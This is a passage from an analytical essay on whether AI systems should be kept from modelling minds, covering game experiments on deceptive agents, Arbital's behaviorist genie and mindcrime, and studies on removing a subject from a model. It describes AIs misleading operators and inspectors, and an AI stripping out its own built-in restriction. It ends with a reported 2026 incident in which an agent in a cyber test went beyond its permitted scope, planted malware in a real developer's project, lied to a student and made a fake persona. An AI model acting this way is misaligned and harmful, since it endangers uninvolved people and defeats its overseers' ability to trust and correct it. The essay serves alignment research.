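Still, the results count against behaviorism as a complete defence. The ordinary learners did not model the shaper's mind. They only learned which moves brought higher rewards, and that was enough for the shaper to steer them. An AI that avoided modelling minds but still learned from rewards would have the same weakness.

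### Detecting a deceiver without understanding it

A player may be able to notice that something is wrong even if it can't model the opponent who is deceiving it. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) designed an agent that does this in *ℵ-IPOMDP*. They sort agents by how many layers of reasoning about others they use. A level −1 agent only reacts to moves. A level 0 agent models its opponent as level −1, a level 1 agent models its opponent as level 0, and so on. No agent can correctly model an opponent at a higher level than its own, because it would have to model the opponent's model of its own complete reasoning.

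They tested the agent in simulations of a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. The level-0 receiver believes it faces one of three simple senders. One makes random offers, and the other two try to keep as much as they can but have different limits on what they will give away. The receiver can get better offers from the selfish senders by refusing bad ones, but it can't influence the random sender, so it accepts any offer from that one.

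A level 1 sender can predict all this, so it pretends to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a selfish sender would be very unlikely to make, and then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to offer a tenth as nine-tenths, so the receiver still believes the sender is random and keeps accepting the low offers. The sender kept 40–70% more than the receiver expected.

Alon and colleagues gave the receiver two checks. For each kind of sender it knows, it simulates 200 series of offers and compares them with the real one. In the first check, the receiver judges whether the real series looks typical by how far a standard file-compression program can shrink it. A series that repeats the same low offer shrinks too much to be random. In the second, it judges whether it has earned about as much as it should have. If no known kind of sender passes both checks, the receiver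 concludes that it is facing something it can't model and refuses every offer for the rest of the game. This hurts both players, but it gives a sender that can predict the refusals a reason to behave better.

The sender knew how the checks worked and adapted to them. It still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and make some better ones. With one setting of the checks, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Against the sender willing to give away more, the best settings raised the receiver's earnings from 0.1 to about 0.2 per round. Against the greedier sender, most settings led quickly to refusal, and the receiver ended up with less than 0.1. The sender's earnings also fell substantially.

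False alarms were common. When the sender was random, even the loosest setting reduced the receiver's earnings from about 0.5 to 0.4 per round, and the strictest settings almost always raised a false alarm. Alon and colleagues call the mechanism overly aggressive. No single setting worked best against every sender, and a deceiver can predict exactly when the alarm will go off and stop just before it does. But a deceiver that imitates an honest player perfectly gains nothing from the deception, so the checks at least limit how much it can take.

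The second game is zero-sum. It has two possible payoff tables, which list the points the column player loses to the row player, and only the row player knows which table is in use. The column player has to guess which from the row player's moves, because neither player sees the scores until the end.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
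| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the first table is in use, a straightforward row player chooses the top row, since it does at least as well as any other row in every column. The column player infers from this which table is in use, chooses the middle column and loses nothing. A level 1 row player opens with the bottom row, as if the second table were in use, so the level 0 column player chooses the left column and loses 4. On average, the deceiver finished 7 points ahead.

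A level 2 column player sees through the bluff. It knows that the first table is in use and that the row player is choosing the bottom row, so it chooses the right column and wins 2 points a round. The level 1 row player can't model this behaviour and treats it as random error. With the new checks, however, it detects that its opponent doesn't match any player it can model, and it switches to the row with the best worst case, which is the honest choice. The column player then returns to the middle column, and both score 0.

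### When more modelling does harm

Reasoning one level deeper than its opponent helped the level 2 player, but Alon reports in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* that deep reasoners can also harm themselves. They are better at seeing through a bluff, but they also find hostile plans in behaviour that is random or innocent. Alon compares this with paranoia, which people usually attribute to too little understanding of other minds.

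In an earlier model by Alon and other researchers, a buyer pretends to be interested in an item it doesn't much want, so that the seller will misjudge its preferences. A seller that expects this learns to ignore what the buyer does. This protects the seller from the trick, but the seller also learns less about sincere buyers.

In an invented example, 5% of the suppliers who write to a company are dishonest, and a purchasing AI catches 90% of those but also wrongly suspects 20% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 suppliers, it correctly rejects 45 and wrongly rejects 190. A simpler AI that catches 60% of the dishonest suppliers and wrongly suspects 2% of the honest ones would correctly reject 30 and wrongly reject 19. The more suspicious AI is the better choice only if missing a dishonest supplier costs the company more than 11 times as much as turning away an honest one.

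Excessive suspicion is a practical objection to detailed models of adversaries, and it applies even if nothing escapes from a sandbox. But the aleph agent has a fairly simple model of its opponents and still raises too many false alarms, so limiting how deeply an AI reasons about others won't by itself stop it from being too suspicious.

### From games to the alignment argument

Ann is in a similar position to an AI that models a blackmailer. Her prediction affects her choice, so an opponent who knows how she turns predictions into choices can control what she does. If she plays at random, he loses that control, just as a blackmailer can't control an AI that is unable to consider threats. The poker results also support this, since the only program that lost to none of the seven was the one that didn't model anyone.

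Ignoring the opponent is a good defence mainly in zero-sum games. In the prisoner's dilemma, only defecting every time is safe whatever the other player does, and it guarantees 1 point a round but gives up the chance of 3 for mutual cooperation. An AI's dealings with suppliers, customers and colleagues are usually more like the prisoner's dilemma than like rock-paper-scissors.

None of these experiments tests the escape argument. Yudkowsky worried that running a detailed model of a hostile mind might be dangerous in itself, whereas Ann loses points because she acts on her model of Ben. She could keep the same count and play at random without harm. The level 1 sender does simulate its opponent's reasoning, but the simulated receiver can only accept or refuse an offer. It cannot write a persuasive message or interfere with the program that runs it.

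The games also provide far more evidence about an opponent than an AI would have about a distant superintelligence. Johanson and colleagues used millions of hands to model each poker program, and even then a small difference between two programs cut the winnings by almost a third. An AI reasoning about a mind it has never observed would have no such record to learn from. The distant mind would have the same problem, because a strategy designed to exploit one AI could fail badly against another.

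## Designs that would keep an AI from modelling minds

Ann could ignore Ben whenever she liked by choosing her moves at random. An AI can't ignore other minds so easily, because people affect most of what it has to predict, and a good predictor uses whatever helps. Its designers would have to build the restriction in. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* outlines how they might limit the AI to an approved class of models of minds. According to the article, such an AI could still be skilled enough with materials and machines to achieve some things that change the world's situation.

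### The behaviorist genie

Arbital lists five aims for the design:

- (a) to avoid mindcrime when the AI models humans
- (b) to keep the AI from modelling distant superintelligences or alien civilisations
- (c) to keep it from manipulating its programmers
- (d) to avoid mindcrime in the AI's own internal processes
- (e) to make it somewhat harder for the AI to improve itself

Only aim (b) is about adversaries in the usual sense. In aim (c), the possible adversary is the AI itself, which can't choose its words for their effect on its programmers if it can't predict how they will react. The aims overlap, but a design could achieve one and miss another. For example, an AI that never thought about aliens might still manipulate its programmers.

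Arbital describes two kinds of design. One is a flexible AI, perhaps able to modify itself, that notices when a problem is about to become a problem about minds and passes it to an approved model. Suppose the AI is planning an office's ventilation and needs to predict when people will open the windows. It would have to notice that this is a question about people, and could then use an approved table instead of imagining a worker who is too hot but reluctant to bother her colleagues. The table might give a 40% chance that somebody opens a window when the temperature is above 24 degrees.

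The other design is a known-algorithm AI, which doesn't improve itself and whose makers have chosen all its abilities. It never gains much ability to model people or distant minds, so there is less to detect. It could still create such models elsewhere, for instance by writing another program to do the modelling, and its makers have to prevent that. Human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI thinks about it, and never approve aliens or ways to manipulate programmers. But Arbital warns that the AI might ask to open a new subject involving people once a second. At five minutes per request, a monitor could review 96 in an eight-hour shift, so reviewing a day's 86,400 requests would take 900 monitors.

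Today's language models fit neither description. Their developers don't choose the algorithms inside them, and the models learn mostly from text that people wrote.

The flexible design needs several parts that nobody has built.

| Part | What it must do | The error it must not make |
|---|---|---|
| A test for the AI's models of the world | Approve enough harmless models for the AI to understand its surroundings | Approving a model that is a person |
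| A test for the AI's own components and planned changes to itself | Approve enough harmless programs to make up the whole AI | Approving a component that is a person |
| A safe class of models of humans, and a detector | Notice every attempt to model a human and send it to the safe class | Missing an attempt, or allowing a model good enough for manipulation |
| A detector for distant civilisations | Stop the attempt to model them, or remove the AI's reason to try | Missing an attempt |
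| A way to make the restrictions last | Keep them in place when the AI changes itself | Letting the AI remove them |

The detector for models of humans may be the hardest of these to build, because it also has to catch models of things that people only influence. For example, an AI that forecasts electricity demand might find that demand jumps halfway through important football matches. It might then add a hidden variable that rises with the tension of the match and falls when play resumes. That variable describes millions of people waiting to make tea, even though people don't appear explicitly in the AI's equations. A strict detector would block the forecast, but if the detector were lax, the AI could refine the variable until it became a fairly good model of a football supporter.

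Even with all these parts, the designers would have to solve most of the other problems of building a safe limited AI. They also couldn't use the AI to study minds, which would rule out several obvious ways to make progress on alignment, including teaching the AI what people mean by their instructions.

Yudkowsky thought a limited AI could manage without much of this knowledge. In a debate with Christiano on Arbital, he gave the example of an AI that makes a burrito without predicting what people would think about the long-term effects of burrito-making machines on society. It tries to avoid unnecessary effects of any kind, tells its users about any large effects it expects, and lets them decide. He thought an AI that decides everything for itself would, more likely than not, be much harder to build.

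Keeping an AI from modelling minds seems reasonable for a simple task like making burritos. But for a complicated machine, somebody has to understand the AI's report, and the AI needs some idea of what the reader knows to write it clearly. Arbital lists a version of this as an unsolved problem: how to get an AI to explain things to its programmers without searching for whatever explanation has the greatest effect on them.

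### Mindcrime

Aims (a) and (d) are moral reasons for the restriction, and would apply even if no modelled mind could do harm. Arbital's *Mindcrime* describes four ways in which an AI might create sentient beings by accident. It might model humans in great detail. It might model alien civilisations, perhaps to work out whether one of them is simulating it. One of its own components might be conscious, even a routine one such as the program that allocates memory across its computers. It might also create and delete conscious models of future versions of itself while deciding how to improve.

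Yudkowsky, in *Nonperson Predicates*, explained the danger with an analogy to astronomy. Early astronomers predicted the planets' positions with combinations of circles. Later astronomers used the laws of gravity to simulate a simplified Uranus from moment to moment, accurately enough to infer Neptune from the remaining errors. The most accurate model of a person might likewise have to simulate the person's thoughts. If asked whether it was conscious, that model would answer yes, for much the same reasons as the person would.

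An efficient AI might avoid creating a conscious model of a person by calculating with probabilities for many possible people at once, without simulating any particular one. Arbital accepts this possibility but notes that such a calculation could still resemble a person closely enough to be conscious. Nobody knows which properties would make it conscious or what an advanced AI's models will look like. The problem would not be limited to AIs that study people, because even the instructions for a toaster oven are easier to understand when the reader considers what the writer meant.

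An AI that writes 100 messages a day for one company and tests each on 1,000 possible versions of the recipient would run 100,000 models of people a day, stopping each as soon as it has the answer. If the models are people, the harm could exceed that of every disaster in history, according to Arbital. It would still be smaller than the loss of humanity's whole future, so one option Arbital lists is to ignore the problem in the early stages.

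Asking a friendly AI what a person is would be circular, though it might seem simpler, because the AI would need the answer before it could safely look for it. According to Arbital, an AI working out what people would conclude after a thousand years of thought is unusually likely to simulate those people.

In the comments, Christiano found this unconvincing. He argued that an AI with even a primitive understanding of Yudkowsky would realise that Yudkowsky would object to being simulated in full, and that it could ask about doubtful cases. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could have many of his remarks on the subject and still be confused about how to apply them to computer programs. Christiano seems right about the most blatant cases. His answer is weaker for moderately detailed models, the kind a useful AI would probably run, because the people it asked wouldn't know the answer either.

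### Testing for nonpersons

As a safeguard, Yudkowsky proposed a nonperson predicate, a test that the AI applies to a computation before running it. According to Arbital's *Nonperson predicate*, the test returns either "Don't know" or "Definitely not a person". It may return "Don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never return "Definitely not a person" for a program that is a person. The designers therefore don't need a full theory of consciousness, as long as they are sure that certain programs lack it.

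The test must never clear a model that is a person, because an AI may consider so many models that even rare errors would add up. If an AI considers a trillion models that are people, and the test wrongly clears one in a billion of them, the AI will create a thousand people.

A test that always returns "Don't know" never mistakenly clears a program that is a person, but an AI that relied on it could hardly think at all. The test has to clear enough programs for the AI to do its job. Suppose it clears any calculation of fewer than a million steps, on the assumption that nothing so small could be conscious. That would cover a budget or the load on a simple beam, but not a weather forecast. To clear the forecast, the designers need a reason other than size to think it isn't a person.

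Designers can't rule out conscious models by approving a whole subject as safe. Many kinds of calculation are Turing-complete, meaning that with enough time and memory they can carry out any computation. Arbital gives the example of gravity. A model of a solar system seems safe, but a large enough system of bodies pulling on each other could work as a computer that runs a person. An AI built to predict accurately also has a reason to find gaps in any test for conscious models. If the test blocks the most accurate model of a human, the next most accurate is likely to be another conscious one that the test fails to recognise.

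A commenter, Bogdan Butnaru, added that the test mustn't create a person while it runs. If the program is a person, starting it to ask whether it feels conscious already creates that person, which the test was meant to prevent. Butnaru thought subtler kinds of analysis might also create one.

Designers would also have to decide what the test should look for. Yudkowsky and Arbital mostly discuss consciousness. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) offers an alternative based on the political philosopher John Rawls, for whom a person is someone with a capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. A program might have these capacities without feeling anything, and a test for sentience would then clear a program that is a person by Rawls's definition. Yudkowsky admitted that he had only trivial nonperson predicates.

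Even a perfect nonperson predicate wouldn't protect an AI from adversaries. A program that searches for ways to break into other programs may feel nothing, and the predicate would then correctly classify it as a nonperson. Someone who worries only about hostile minds doesn't need the predicate, which removes two of the hardest parts from Arbital's list.

### Leaving one subject out

The remaining parts are forms of epistemic exclusion, which keeps an AI ignorant of a chosen subject. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) also included restricted, less accurate models of the subject, which ideally the AI doesn't want to improve. He wrote that nobody had yet investigated how to build an exclusion that an AI would keep when it modified itself.

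Such designs are difficult because most facts are linked to many others. An AI that must never learn what is in your basement still has to predict your electricity bill, the damp in the kitchen floor and the noises at night. It might explain all three by assuming there is a "load 7" that hums and draws 800 watts after heavy rain. Load 7 is a pump in the basement, although the AI has no explicit belief about the basement. If the designers delete load 7, the AI's predictions get worse, so it has a reason to invent something similar. Yudkowsky expected many simple designs to fail in this way.

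His other example is a good mathematician who never learns whether 333 is prime. She would have to avoid adding up its digits, since they total 9, which means 333 is divisible by 3. She would also have to be careful when anyone asked her to multiply 3 by 111.

Aliens should be easier to exclude. Nobody has observed any, so the AI doesn't need them to explain everyday events such as a bill or a noise. According to Arbital, leaving them out shouldn't disturb the rest of the AI's picture of the world. The AI might still have reason to model them when it tries to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations when the galaxy seems old and large enough for them to have spread through it.

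Suppose somebody asks the AI why we have found no signs of alien civilisations. Perhaps life is rare, or civilisations die young, or they exist and keep quiet. To judge how likely the last answer is, the AI has to consider why they would keep quiet, perhaps because they fear each other, and then what each would expect the others to do. It has gone from astronomy to the plans of distant superintelligences in a few sensible steps.

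Arbital advises keeping a first AI from thinking about aliens at all. To do this, the designers would have to remove both the question and the AI's motive for asking it. If they deleted only the conclusion, the AI would derive it again the next time it studied the sky. If the exclusion worked, the AI would report that it had no answer and would not look for one.

Yudkowsky noted that an exclusion always has some practical purpose, and that a partial one may be enough to serve it. For example, an AI could believe there is a 10% chance that other civilisations exist but have no idea what they want, and not knowing would be enough to protect it from their blackmail.

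An online post, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, argues that a capable AI would remove the exclusion. In its example, an AI reads Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*, in which hackers hunt an opponent whose slow replies suggest that he is far from Earth. The AI wonders how it can be sure who made it, and notices that it can't think about distant superintelligences in relation to its values. The obvious explanation is that its makers added this exclusion to protect it, but aliens who had already taken control of it and were posing as its makers might have added it too. The AI removes the exclusion to check.

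The story assumes that the AI can suspect that aliens have tampered with it, which is one of the thoughts the exclusion was meant to prevent. So the exclusion had failed before the AI removed it. Still, the story is a fair warning about partial exclusions, because an AI that knows a subject exists but finds it can't think about it has a reason to investigate. The post proposes making the AI's reasoning robust against such minds instead, but acknowledges that it has no method for doing so.

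### What each ban takes away

The table compares a ban on modelling distant superintelligences with a ban on modelling any mind beyond an approved crude level.

| Question for the AI | Ban on distant superintelligences | Ban on all minds |
|---|---|---|
| How thick must this beam be? | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Why is the sky silent? | Gives no full answer | Gives no full answer |
| What did the operator mean by "a small machine"? | Unaffected | Uses a fixed rule or asks |
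| Will this supplier deliver on time? | Unaffected | Uses past deliveries only |
| What will the fraudster try next? | Unaffected | Recognises old tricks only |
| How would a redesigned version of the AI reason? | Unaffected | Gives no full answer |

The narrow ban limits the AI's knowledge on only one question, while the broad ban affects most questions that involve people, as well as what the AI can know about itself. But the narrow ban does nothing about fraudsters, hackers or other AIs on Earth, the adversaries an AI is most likely to meet, and it doesn't stop the AI from manipulating its own operators.

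### Thoughts on Human Models

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, makes the most careful case for avoiding models of people, and its argument doesn't depend on aliens. It calls for more research into safe AI that doesn't rely on modelling humans. Kumar and Garrabrant were thinking mainly of systems that learn what people approve of.

The main reason given for these designs was that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI models human minds. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and human inspectors review the plan. As an invented example, half of the AI's designs are good, and the inspectors approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 90% chance of being good. Now suppose the AI also knows what impresses inspectors and includes it in every plan, so that they approve 80% of the bad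 designs and still approve 90% of the good ones. The chance that an approved design is good drops to 53%, barely above the 50% chance before inspection.

An AI that doesn't model people can still end up fooling its developers, because by rejecting bad designs and rebuilding the system, they may gradually select a version that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant thought this pressure was weaker, since it acts only when somebody rebuilds the system.

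Their second concern was bugs. If a programming error reverses the sign of its goal, an AI built to solve puzzles will avoid solving them, but one built to satisfy human preferences will look for whatever people hate most. A small change can also turn a system that models people well into one that manipulates them. An AI that cares about exactly what humans care about is also open to the kind of blackmail that surrogate goals are meant to deflect.

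They also mentioned mindcrime, and the possibility that a system built to predict people might develop a part with its own aims, because people have aims. They thought modelling humans made such a part only slightly more likely.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that this approach has drawbacks. An AI that knows nothing of people might prove theorems or build things atom by atom, but it isn't obvious how anyone would use those abilities to bring about a good future. People would have to specify every task in full, and they usually leave out something they care about. It may also be impossible to remove all information about people from the tasks. Designing a transit system requires knowing something about its passengers, and even an abstract puzzle contains clues about whoever set it. Copying some aspects of human thought may also be the best way to do certain jobs, and human preferences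 might be hard to separate from those aspects.

They didn't consider their arguments decisive. They concluded that developers should decide early whether an AI should model humans, because if it is a good idea it is important to do it very well, and if it is a bad idea it is best not to do it at all. They suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Language model developers have since trained their systems on human text.

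### Hiding what people are like

Christiano considered a related idea in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). Developers want an AI to answer questions honestly, but training may teach it to predict what a human would say, because that earns the same rewards and may be easier to learn. If the AI knew too little about people to predict them, it might have to answer honestly instead.

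Christiano doubted that anyone could keep the AI ignorant enough. Anything people make shows something of how they think. A tool's handle reveals the size of a hand, and the way a library arranges its books reveals which subjects its users consider similar. Training also reveals how humans see the world, through the answers that developers reward. He was uneasy about any method that depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. He preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of humans, though he might return to this one if everything else failed.

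In the comments, somebody suggested making the AI forget what it learns about the forbidden subject. A reply discussed doing this by training the AI to defeat a second program that tries to extract facts about people from the AI's internal states. If the second program already contains such facts, its correct answers don't show that the AI contains them too. If it starts without them, developers have to limit its time or computing power so that it can't learn them by itself, and the AI may then be able to hide what it has learned.

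These objections are weaker for distant superintelligences. They have left no tools or libraries for an AI to study, so designers would only have to hide what people have written about them and the reasoning that leads an AI to think of them.

### Removing a subject from a trained model

Experiments on language models show how well developers can remove a subject from a model's knowledge. The most direct approach is to remove it from the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with knowledge related to biological weapons, using harmless facts about virology and laboratory methods as a stand-in for the dangerous ones. The filter flagged documents that contained two or more terms from a list of suspicious words. The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed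 some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On the harder of two tests, which didn't show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models in which the subject had only been suppressed after training.

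A filtered model still answered well when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. Another technique, which scrambles a model's internal processing of the subject, helped prevent this, but no combination of techniques withstood both the extra training and the passage. Teaching the models false biology did not help, and in many cases it raised their scores, perhaps because it made them more familiar with the subject.

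Filtering has worked less well against bad behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data, some of the resulting models were easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies that don't depend on such facts.

They didn't test models of minds, but on this account the broad ban looks nearly hopeless for a language model. Knowledge of how people think is in every novel, news report and customer complaint, not just 8% of documents, and predicting people is more a general skill than a set of facts. Even if a filter removed all of that knowledge, each message from a user would give the model new evidence about a mind.

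The narrow ban looks better, because few documents discuss distant superintelligences and a filter could probably find most of them. But a capable model that knows some astronomy and game theory could still come up with the idea by itself. Filtering works better for facts about viruses, because nobody can work out which mutations a virus developed in a laboratory just by thinking about it, so a model that hasn't read the answer won't know it.

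Developers can also try to remove a model's knowledge of a subject after training, which researchers call unlearning. This is harder in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found that conventional methods removed sensitive information from the final answers but consistently left it in the steps. Such a leak would be a complete failure for behaviorism in particular, because the aim is to stop the AI from having the thought, not just from stating it in its answer.

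The same work proposed a method that also disrupts the intermediate steps, and reported that the model reasoned as well as before. *REDaCT* (2026), which proposes a competing method, found that the earlier method suppressed the information but often made the model's reasoning incoherent or repetitive, or caused it to break off before reaching an answer. If removing a limited set of facts can do this, removing all knowledge of minds would presumably do much more damage.

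Another problem is that an AI system is now often more than one model. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) reviewed methods for removing a subject from systems that also have memory, search tools and other AIs to talk to. They concluded that tests on the model alone can't establish that the subject is gone from these other places, or that it will stay gone after the next update, and they recommend checking whether it comes back. To check this for the narrow ban, developers could filter everything written about alien minds out of the training data, give the finished model its usual tools and plenty of time, and ask it why we have found no signs of alien civilisations.

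## The case that refusing to model other minds is an overreaction

Developers might not want an AI that never works out what other minds are thinking, even if they could build one. Harms called a ban on modelling minds in general "an extreme overreaction", and Christiano had raised his own objections on Arbital years earlier. Harms agrees that some minds are dangerous to think about in depth, because an AI that puts a lot of effort into predicting an adversary's exact thoughts gives that adversary power over the AI's thoughts. But he expects any halfway intelligent being to notice this, which suggests that a capable AI might avoid such thoughts without a special rule. Most of his and Christiano's objections apply to a ban on modelling all minds and are much weaker against a ban on modelling distant superintelligences.

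### Whether anyone has ever been a behaviorist

Harms doubts that an intelligent being could deal with people regularly without modelling their minds. He thinks even Skinner would probably have admitted that an animal is sometimes "seeking food". Anyone who says this is already modelling the animal's mind, because they are explaining its behavior by what it wants. Harms suspects that no person of normal intelligence has ever been a behaviorist in Yudkowsky's sense, and he leaves it to Yudkowsky to argue that this is possible.

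One reader replied that such people did exist. The reader had come across traces of behaviorism in linguistics and psychology courses, and still met scientists who wanted to model language from a large collection of texts without modeling whatever produced them. The reader thought this was a very bad but influential way to study the mind.

These examples show that people can adopt behaviorism as a theory of their subject, but Harms doubted that anyone could live by it. A linguist who describes language without mentioning minds still wonders why his wife is annoyed.

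Suppose a psychologist records that a rat presses a lever twice a minute after a meal and 20 times a minute after 12 hours without food. These figures predict how often the rat will press. If somebody then disconnects the lever and puts the food behind a door, the figures still predict that a hungry rat will press the lever, while someone who thinks "the rat wants food" will expect it to try the door. People meet new situations all day, so an AI that relied on tables of their past behavior instead of modeling their minds would keep needing new figures. It might be possible to build, but it would cope badly with anything unfamiliar.

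However, Yudkowsky's one-line summary rules out only "predictively-accurate detail", and "the rat wants food" contains hardly any, no more than "the fraudster wants money". So Harms's objection works against the instruction not to model minds at all, which is also in Yudkowsky's list, but not against the milder summary. Following the summary still requires somebody to decide how much detail is too much, and the list gives no limit.

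### An AI that has to understand its operators

Harms also argues that behaviorism conflicts with other items on Yudkowsky's list. Conceptual legibility means that the AI should think, as far as possible, in terms its operators could describe briefly, so it needs some idea of how they see things. Operator-looping means that the operators should do any vital thinking they can, so the AI needs some idea of what they are capable of.

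Harms's most serious charge is that a behaviorist AI probably couldn't be corrigible. It would have to distinguish its operators from the rest of its surroundings, and an operator who says "shut down" from one who is explaining what to do when somebody says "shut down". Harms thinks an AI that can't represent its operators' desire to fix it is bound to fail at this.

Part of the problem has a simple solution, because a shutdown switch on the wall works no matter who presses it or what they are thinking. Three of the four conditions for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues proposed are mostly about equipment and programs. Modeling the operators matters most for the remaining condition, that the AI doesn't manipulate them.

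Suppose an AI writes reports on its own plans and learns from whether its operators approve them. They approve 70% of plans when the cost is on the first page and 90% when it is in an appendix, so the AI learns to put the cost in the appendix. It has learned to mislead people using only these approval rates, with no model of anyone's mind. It can't notice that it is misleading them, because it would have to realise that the operators want to know the cost and are approving plans because they missed it. An AI that did realise this could move the cost back to the first page, but it could also look for better places to hide it.

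Modelling its operators therefore makes a well-intentioned AI more honest and a badly intentioned one more dangerous. Harms's programme relies on training the AI to want to be corrigible, whereas Yudkowsky was writing for builders in a hurry, who can't count on having got the AI's aims right. A reader of Harms's review also cautioned that if an AI studies corrigibility and uses what it learns to predict what its trainers will reward, it is much more likely to end up pursuing the reward.

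Arbital suggests a possible exception for programmers. The AI could have a more sophisticated model of some of their intentions, as long as the model wasn't good enough to manipulate them. Arbital concedes much of Harms's point here, but the limit would be hard to set. To know what an operator means by "soon", the AI has to know how impatient she is, and knowing that also lets it predict when she is likely to approve a plan without reading it.

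Harms considered keeping the rule but applying it only to enemies. He expected Yudkowsky to reject this change, because the rule is also meant to stop the AI from scheming to get around its operators. The narrower rule also wouldn't prevent mindcrime, since an AI could still run detailed and possibly conscious models of its customers.

### What the ban would cost

In a comment on Arbital's page about the behaviorist genie, Christiano wrote that it would be "shocking" if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He thought they would do so only if all reasonable approaches to controlling AI had failed and either the world had become very well coordinated or a very well-coordinated group had taken it over. He could imagine the idea becoming relevant one day, but he didn't think it was worth anyone's time until they ran out of urgent problems.

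Arbital itself calls the restriction "very severe", but argues that a limited AI may still be able to do the one thing its builders need, even if it is useless for customer service.

That defence works only if the builders have time. Suppose one laboratory accepts the ban and needs three years to develop a technology that would make the world safer. A competitor without the ban sells its AI to everyone, spends the income on more computers, and builds something dangerous in two years, so the first laboratory's caution achieves nothing. Yudkowsky's fictional civilisation doesn't have this problem, because a single project builds its AI on behalf of everyone. His list therefore depends on the coordination that Christiano thought so unlikely, and it is of little use to a company that sells a chatbot.

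The cost objection barely touches the narrow ban. An AI that can't think about distant superintelligences would lose very few customers.

### Whether the ban only hides a fault

Christiano also doubted that the ban would make AI much easier to control. He found it hard to imagine an AI that developers had more or less under control until it started thinking about people. He called such a failure a "super scary bug" and a sign of something deeply wrong that would probably cause trouble in some other way.

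The dangers described in earlier sections mostly support the view that refusing to model other minds is an overreaction. An AI that gives in to an imagined blackmailer has a bad policy on threats, and one that obeys an imagined simulator has a badly defined goal. Both faults would remain if the AI stopped thinking about aliens, and a blackmailer on Earth could still exploit the bad policy on threats.

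Yudkowsky's best answer is that he never meant the ban to work alone. Suppose the other safeguards have a 10% chance of failing against a particular attack, and the ban has a 20% chance. If the failures are independent, both fail 2% of the time. But Christiano's objection implies they aren't independent. Suppose a deep fault, such as a tendency to look for a way around any restriction, causes half of the other safeguards' failures and always defeats the ban too. The chance that everything fails is then 6%. The ban is still worth having, but it removes 40% of the risk instead of 80%.

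A ban also makes the underlying fault harder to find, because developers can't see that an AI would give in to threats if it never considers any. A less drastic option, which Arbital mentions as a hope, is to add safeguards that sound an alarm when an AI begins to imagine distant superintelligences imagining how to hack it. Developers could then stop the AI and look for the fault. They would still need a way to detect such thoughts, but they wouldn't have to remove the subject from everything the AI knows.

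### Whether an AI would think of it anyway

In another comment on Arbital, Christiano argued that if people can imagine a distant superintelligence hacking an AI, it is "pretty futile" to try to keep a sophisticated AI from considering the possibility. He was much more optimistic about straightforward ways to prevent the harm itself. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about this because they had different expectations of how sophisticated AIs would be structured.

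People can consider a scenario without working it out in detail. Everyone who read Roko's post in 2010 considered a hostile superintelligence, but none of them could have reproduced the superintelligence's reasoning. An AI might also note the possibility and go no further, which would satisfy a rule against detail. But an AI is better able to continue than those readers were, and it may have a reason to if the answer seems relevant to its task. The futility objection is therefore strong against a ban on considering the idea but weaker against a ban on working out the details.

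Either ban is harder to maintain if the AI keeps learning after release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a comparable restriction in protein AI models that anyone can download in full. It reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data was effective and selective, but that the effects might not survive further training.

### An attack by an AI with fake identities

In July 2026, an AI agent (a system that works on a task by itself over many steps) attacked people who had nothing to do with its task. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI was testing whether agents could find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment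 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these runs, out of 43, to its own model Claude Mythos 5. The tenth involved an OpenAI model.

*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the instructions wrongly said the intended route was off limits, which made the task very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules. The error doesn't fully explain what happened, because AISI found similar behaviour in some runs with correct instructions.

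In the worst case, the agent tried to break in through somebody else's software. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent noticed a developer's email address used a domain it had also seen in the test network's records. It wrongly concluded that infecting the developer's projects would give it control of a machine in the test. It then proposed a change to one of them, a network-scanning program called myNetwork, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The change contained hidden code for installing malware.

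NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters story, describes how Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, found the hidden code while looking for projects to contribute to and posted a warning. The agent insisted that its change was harmless. It then opened a second account as "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany, who agreed with it and urged the project's maintainer to accept the change. Demir wondered whether he had accused somebody unfairly, so he ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help check it. Both checks supported him, and the maintainer rejected the change.

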